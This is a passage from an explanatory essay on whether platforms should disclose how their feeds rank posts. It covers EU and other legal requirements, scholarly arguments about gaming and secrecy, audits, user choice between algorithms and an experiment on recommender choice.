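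X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024, a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to state opinions on contested subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law. A state could more easily defend a requirement to publish ranking weights, as these are factual, but it would still have to show that the burden wasn't too great. A company could also argue that the weights express its judgement about what deserves attention.

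The table compares who receives the information under each law with what it offers someone who wants to game a feed.

| Law | Who receives the information | Help for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Everyone | Little, as platforms can name broad factors |
| DSA, Article 17 | The author, with a version for the public database | Some, since notices show which posts a filter caught |
| DSA, Article 40 | Regulators and researchers | Very little unless it leaks |
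| P2B Regulation | Sellers and websites | Little, and platforms may withhold what would enable manipulation |
| China's 2022 rules | Users get the principles, the regulator gets more | Little |
| Texas's 2021 law | Everyone | Depends on how much detail courts would demand |

### How many people use what the law provides

Articles 15 and 24 of the DSA require platforms to publish, among other figures, the number of complaints they received, decisions they reversed and disputes that went to outside bodies, as well as their average number of monthly users in the EU. None of the figures the DSA requires shows how many people opened the explanation of the main ranking parameters, switched to the unprofiled feed or were still using it a month later.

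Evidence from elsewhere suggests that few people look at platforms' explanations of how they rank feeds. Article 27 allows platforms to put the whole explanation in documentation, which takes more steps to reach than the settings, and few of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed had explored even the settings. Official audits have checked that feed options exist but haven't studied how people use them.

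Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator could ask a platform how many people switch feeds, and researchers could request the same data if they were studying whether the option to switch reduces a risk such as TikTok's rabbit holes. The most useful comparison would be between periods when the platform remembered a user's choice and periods when it reset the choice. If many more people stayed with the feed not based on profiling once the setting lasted, low use beforehand would reflect the app's design more than viewers' preferences.

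## The dispute over how much to disclose

People disagree about whether platforms should publish far more about ranking than the law requires. Some defend secrecy as protection against spam, while others think platforms exaggerate that danger. Some critics doubt that explaining a feed to its users does much good, and would prefer independent audits or letting users choose the ranking themselves. Several of these views are compatible. X, for example, publishes its ranking weights but keeps part of its spam detection secret.

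### Secrecy as protection

Platforms publicly defend secrecy with little more than phrases such as X's "security reasons" and "gameability". *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) supplies much of the missing argument, though it sets out the trade-offs rather than campaigning for secrecy.

If restaurants post fake reviews of themselves, the review site can collect more data, change its scoring often, rely on facts that are hard to change, or hide how the scoring works. Bambauer and Zarsky find drawbacks in all four. Extra data costs money and can make a model less reliable. Frequent changes favor the cheaters with the most resources to keep up. Facts that are hard to change, such as a person's postcode or job, can count against people who have done nothing wrong. On social media, relying on an account's age would similarly hold back honest newcomers. Hiding the scoring method at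 least lets the site keep using its best signals.

The best reason to hide how a feed ranks posts is that gaming the ranking hurts people who don't do it. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that people who don't game a system end up subsidising those who do, and that some refuse on moral grounds to fake anything. In a feed, honest creators can lose places in the ranking to those who buy replies.

But their example of drug couriers shows how this protection can fail. One set of American police guidelines listed a single key on the ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener as signs of a courier's car. A large drug ring can work out such signs from its drivers' past encounters with the police, then give its drivers more keys and clean cars. Innocent drivers and small-time criminals are less able to do this, or have less reason to, so they face a larger share of the searches. A spammer with thousands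 of accounts can likewise work out what a platform looks for by comparing the accounts it catches with those it misses.

Some gaming also has defenders. In 2016, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, after a rumour that police were using Facebook to identify protesters. These check-ins count as gaming under Bambauer and Zarsky's neutral definition, and the two treat such resistance as a benefit to people's autonomy.

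### Conditions for harmful gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies and governments too readily cite the threat of gaming to justify secrecy. In their view, disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold. The table applies these conditions to three facts about X's ranking.

| Condition | Replies raise a post's score | Authors with few followers can get a boost | Which wording the spam detector flags |
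|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is only loosely tied to what the platform wants to measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can change it | Yes | Only by opening new accounts | Yes |
| Changing it is worth the effort | Sometimes, if strangers become likelier to reply | Rarely, as the boost ends at 1,000 views | Yes, since rewording is cheap |
| The change makes nothing better except the score | Often | Yes | Yes |

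By this test, X has a good reason to withhold the spam detector's instructions, a weaker one to hide the value of replies, and almost none to hide the boost. Cofone and Strandburg add that even when all four conditions hold, the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the harm.

They give several reasons why harmful gaming is rarer than people assume. Some signals, such as likes on social media, are so obvious that naming them reveals nothing. Changing a result often means altering several signals together, which takes more effort than altering one. Fooling an algorithm can even correct its mistakes, as when job applicants change their names to get past a biased screening tool. Similarly, if a filter wrongly demoted every video that mentioned suicide, a creator who wrote "unalive" in a video about suicide prevention would be correcting a mistake.

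Companies also have a motive to exaggerate the danger of gaming, because secrecy hides how weak their signals are. Cofone and Strandburg describe a software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. The company could keep this criterion secret, or it could switch to grades in software engineering courses and announce the change, which would give applicants a reason to study.

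The argument is less convincing for feeds than for parole, credit and hiring, the cases Cofone and Strandburg mostly discuss. Few people would move house to improve a risk score, but anyone can ask friends for comments. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who dismiss the worry about gaming for credit scores but accept it for search engines, where people can set up networks of links. Feeds are closer to search engines in this respect. A platform also can't switch to a stronger signal as easily as the software company could, because funny videos have no equivalent of grades.

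### Audits instead of explanations

Other critics think that showing users how ranking works is not enough to hold a platform to account. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it, and describe ten limitations of transparency. X's users can read that replies between people who follow each other get extra weight, but those who object can only complain or leave.

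*Transparent to whom* argues that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience. Most users won't be that audience, since even Luria's volunteers tended to skip the explanation and go to the controls. Regulators and researchers can do more with the same information, and regulators can also order changes.

The communication scholar Elizabeth Dubois told a Canadian parliamentary committee that publishing an algorithm for everyone raises a real concern that people will game it. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she suggested publishing tests of how an algorithm had worked, so that outsiders could check it without learning how to get round it. She also wanted a record of its designers' decisions, which could show, for instance, whether staff had warned that a new weight on comments would reward anger.

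Public disclosure can partly make up for weaknesses in audits. Meta's official auditors overlooked how people experienced Facebook's feed options. A programmer reading X's public code found exemptions in its spam detector that an auditor with a fixed list of questions might never have looked for. Explanations also give auditors something to test. Researchers could expose TikTok's false explanations only because TikTok had published them.

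### A choice of algorithms

Some people understand how a feed works and still dislike it. When Meta published more about its ranking in 2023, Fortune (2023) suggested this might dispel some wild theories, but cited The Verge's point that users may be uncomfortable with how such systems work. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies optimise feeds for advertisers first and users second. Explaining the ranking doesn't change that priority, but users who could switch to another company's ranking without losing their connections to friends might get a feed that puts them first.

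In 1997, Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined a future in which online shops and recommendation systems belonged to separate firms, so that people could shop anywhere with the recommender they liked best. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed a version of this arrangement for large platforms, which they called "middleware". Bluesky now lets users subscribe to different feeds. These approaches all depend on people being able to tell a good ranking from a bad one.

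Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this ability online with 284 Americans. They chose among lotteries instead of posts, because a researcher can calculate how well a lottery suits each person. To measure their taste for risk, Schleef first asked them for the smallest sure sum they would prefer to a 50% chance of $10. They then picked from lists of ten lotteries, each with its own chances of paying $0, $5 or $10.

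One algorithm ranked lotteries by how well they suited the person. The other also factored in what a platform would have to pay out, so it favoured lotteries that the person would like but that paid less on average. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds. Schleef labelled them only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and didn't tell participants how either worked.

The self-interested algorithm led participants to choose lotteries worth about $0.70 less on average. They adapted to it, taking the top lottery 21% of the time, compared with 45% under the better algorithm. Before the last ten rounds, Schleef gave them $1 to spend on raising their chances of getting either algorithm. The chances started at 50% each, and every extra percentage point cost $0.02. On average, participants paid $0.14 for the better algorithm, counting payments for the worse one as negative. That raised its chances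 to 57%.

Nobody had a financial reason to pay for the better algorithm, though this preference looks sensible. Only one of the ten rounds could pay out. Spending the whole dollar would have raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, which was worth only $0.35 because $0.70 was at stake. The better algorithm didn't save time either, since people took about 18 seconds per choice with both. Their gains, time savings and attitudes to risk, together with the order of the algorithms, explained only about 3% of the differences in what they paid.

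Schleef concludes that offering a choice may not be enough to protect consumers, and expects people to find real choices harder because products differ in more ways than lotteries do. But the experiment tested choice without explanation. Participants had ten rounds to detect a difference that showed only on average, and one sentence about the second algorithm's aim might have helped them. Schleef suggests studying this next. Viewers also have longer to get to know a feed and can tell whether they enjoyed a post, although they can't see what they missed.

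Schleef also suggests that platforms could charge for better recommendations. People who couldn't pay would then get the ranking that serves the platform's interests.

### Whether secrecy stops professionals

Secrecy is easier to justify if it stops professional manipulators than if it only confuses ordinary users. In the Kenyan experiment, it limited gaming, but only by ordinary phone users. Professionals have manipulated rankings with much less information than published weights would give them. Link sellers built a business around Google's ranking without knowing its formula, and Instagram influencers formed comment pods when the company had told them little about how its ranking worked.

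Much of what secrecy would protect is already public. Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* lists predictions that TikTok's ranking uses, including whether a viewer will like, comment on or play a video. The list is based on a 2021 report in *The New York Times*. In December 2025, Mosseri volunteered that Instagram first shows a post to a small audience and widens its reach if it does well, according to Storyboard18's *Adam Mosseri explains how Instagram ranks posts compared to TikTok*. He presented this as good news for small accounts because one strong post can reach many people. An engagement pod could also conclude from it that its comments are most useful in the first few minutes.

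Hiding a spam detector doesn't stop professional spammers, but it makes each attempt require more resources, because they have to risk accounts to learn what the detector catches, and the platform can change the rule once they have. Hiding the general ranking rule, by contrast, mostly keeps information from people who have no spare accounts to test it with.

### Who can pay for advice

Secrecy also raises a question of fairness, because people can sell knowledge of the ranking that a published rule would give beginners for free. Bambauer and Zarsky expect gaming to favour the wealthy and educated when it requires information or money. YouTube creators have paid experts and a guild for theories about the algorithm, and well-connected applicants did better in Ghalme and colleagues' loan simulation.

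Publication doesn't make the contest equal, however. Professionals can still follow every release more closely, and bot owners can still fake replies more cheaply.

The rich don't always have the advantage. Bambauer and Zarsky note that newer firms can find it easier to game their reputations because they have less history to outweigh. A restaurant with 10 reviews averaging three stars needs only 10 fake five-star reviews to raise its average to four, while one with 1,000 reviews and the same average needs 1,000 fakes. Relying on long track records would stop the small restaurant from gaming its rating, but would also make it harder for honest new restaurants to get noticed.

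Comparing small and large creators before and after X published its ranking weights would give the most direct evidence on fairness. If openness helped beginners, the share of views should have risen most for those without access to paid advice. X has the view counts, but it would have to ask creators where they got their information.

### Who loses when people game a feed

Whether gaming the ranking harms users depends on who does it, though platforms often describe it as a threat to users. A viewer who skips videos she enjoys to keep her feed varied misleads the platform about her tastes, but other viewers lose little. A creator who buys replies takes a place in the feed from a better post, which hurts both viewers and other creators. Gaming by viewers is therefore a poor reason to keep the ranking secret from them.

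Gaming the ranking can also harm viewers while helping the platform, at least for a time. After Facebook's 2018 change, many users thought their feeds had got worse, yet the number of daily users mostly rose. Such a platform has less reason to stop the gaming than its viewers would like. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's warning that the companies that decide what to disclose have interests of their own.

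Some of the harm is wasted effort, which Bambauer and Zarsky count separately from errors in the result. In an Instagram pod of 30 people who each post once a day, every member has to write 29 comments a day. If all creators joined such pods, the feed might look much as it did before, but everyone would still have to write the comments.

### What code explains about a neural network

X's formula is simple enough to work out by hand, but the probabilities in it come from a neural network, a model that learns patterns from data. The formula doesn't show why the network rates one viewer as likely to reply and another as likely to scroll past. Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that publishing an algorithm's variables and weights is therefore not enough, and that any useful disclosure must also cover its training data.

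Narayanan complained in his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people too often treat social media algorithms as black boxes that nobody can understand. Outsiders learned a good deal about X's filters and weights from its code, even without the trained model. Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that a company using machine learning can say where its training data came from even if it can't explain how its model combines signals.

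The complexity of these models also weakens the case for secrecy. If even engineers can't say exactly what will raise a prediction, a creator who reads the weights can't easily do so either. A platform therefore can't consistently claim both that its ranking is too complicated to explain and that any explanation would let people control it. It could still reasonably worry that creators will use the weights to decide what to ask users to do. For example, the large weight on copied links gives creators a reason to ask users to copy links, even if nobody knows whether it will work.

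Test results may be more useful to viewers than code. Kaplan and colleagues learned what TikTok's "Not Interested" option does by using it on test accounts, without needing to see inside the model. Such tests show what the ranking does but not what its designers intended, so they work best alongside the kind of record Dubois asked for.

### Different detail for different people

Several proposals fall between full openness and secrecy, either giving different information to different people or withholding only the riskiest parts. In an early example, Reddit published its code but kept secret the "vote fuzzing" that protected its voting system from spam bots, as Christian Sandvig and colleagues described in 2014 in a passage quoted by Cofone and Strandburg. The table compares this with later approaches.

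| Approach | What everyone gets | What researchers or regulators get | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, as described in 2014 | Most of the code | Nothing extra specified | The vote-fuzzing code |
| Cofone and Strandburg | The signals used and where the training data came from | Nothing extra specified | The weights, where these would enable harmful gaming |
| Dubois | Test results and a history of design decisions | Nothing extra specified | Details that would help people get round the system |
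| EU's Digital Services Act | The main factors in the ranking | Unpublished data and, for regulators, the design and internal tests | The weights, if the platform prefers |
| X since August 2026 | Code, weights and a small demonstration model | Whatever the law requires | The full trained model and some spam detection |

Cofone and Strandburg argue that people who know an algorithm's signals but not their weights will find it hard to game. Their proposal suits a bank better than a social media feed, because creators can narrow down the weights from their view counts. Withholding the weights may therefore keep more information from viewers than from the people trying to game the ranking.

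The European approach lets a regulator inspect a spam detector without showing spammers how it works, and lets approved researchers publish a conclusion without publishing the rule behind it. With access to TikTok's records, for example, researchers could find out why some of its explanations were false. But the public has to trust a small group to ask the right questions, and that group needs the platform's cooperation, which X failed to give before its 2025 fine.

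Platforms can also delay disclosure instead of limiting who sees it, as X does with Community Notes ratings. To limit gaming, a platform could publish each set of ranking weights only after replacing it. Researchers could then check past feeds against the rules that applied at the time. Creators would still learn something about the current ranking if the new weights were close to the old ones, so the delay would protect the platform most after a large change.
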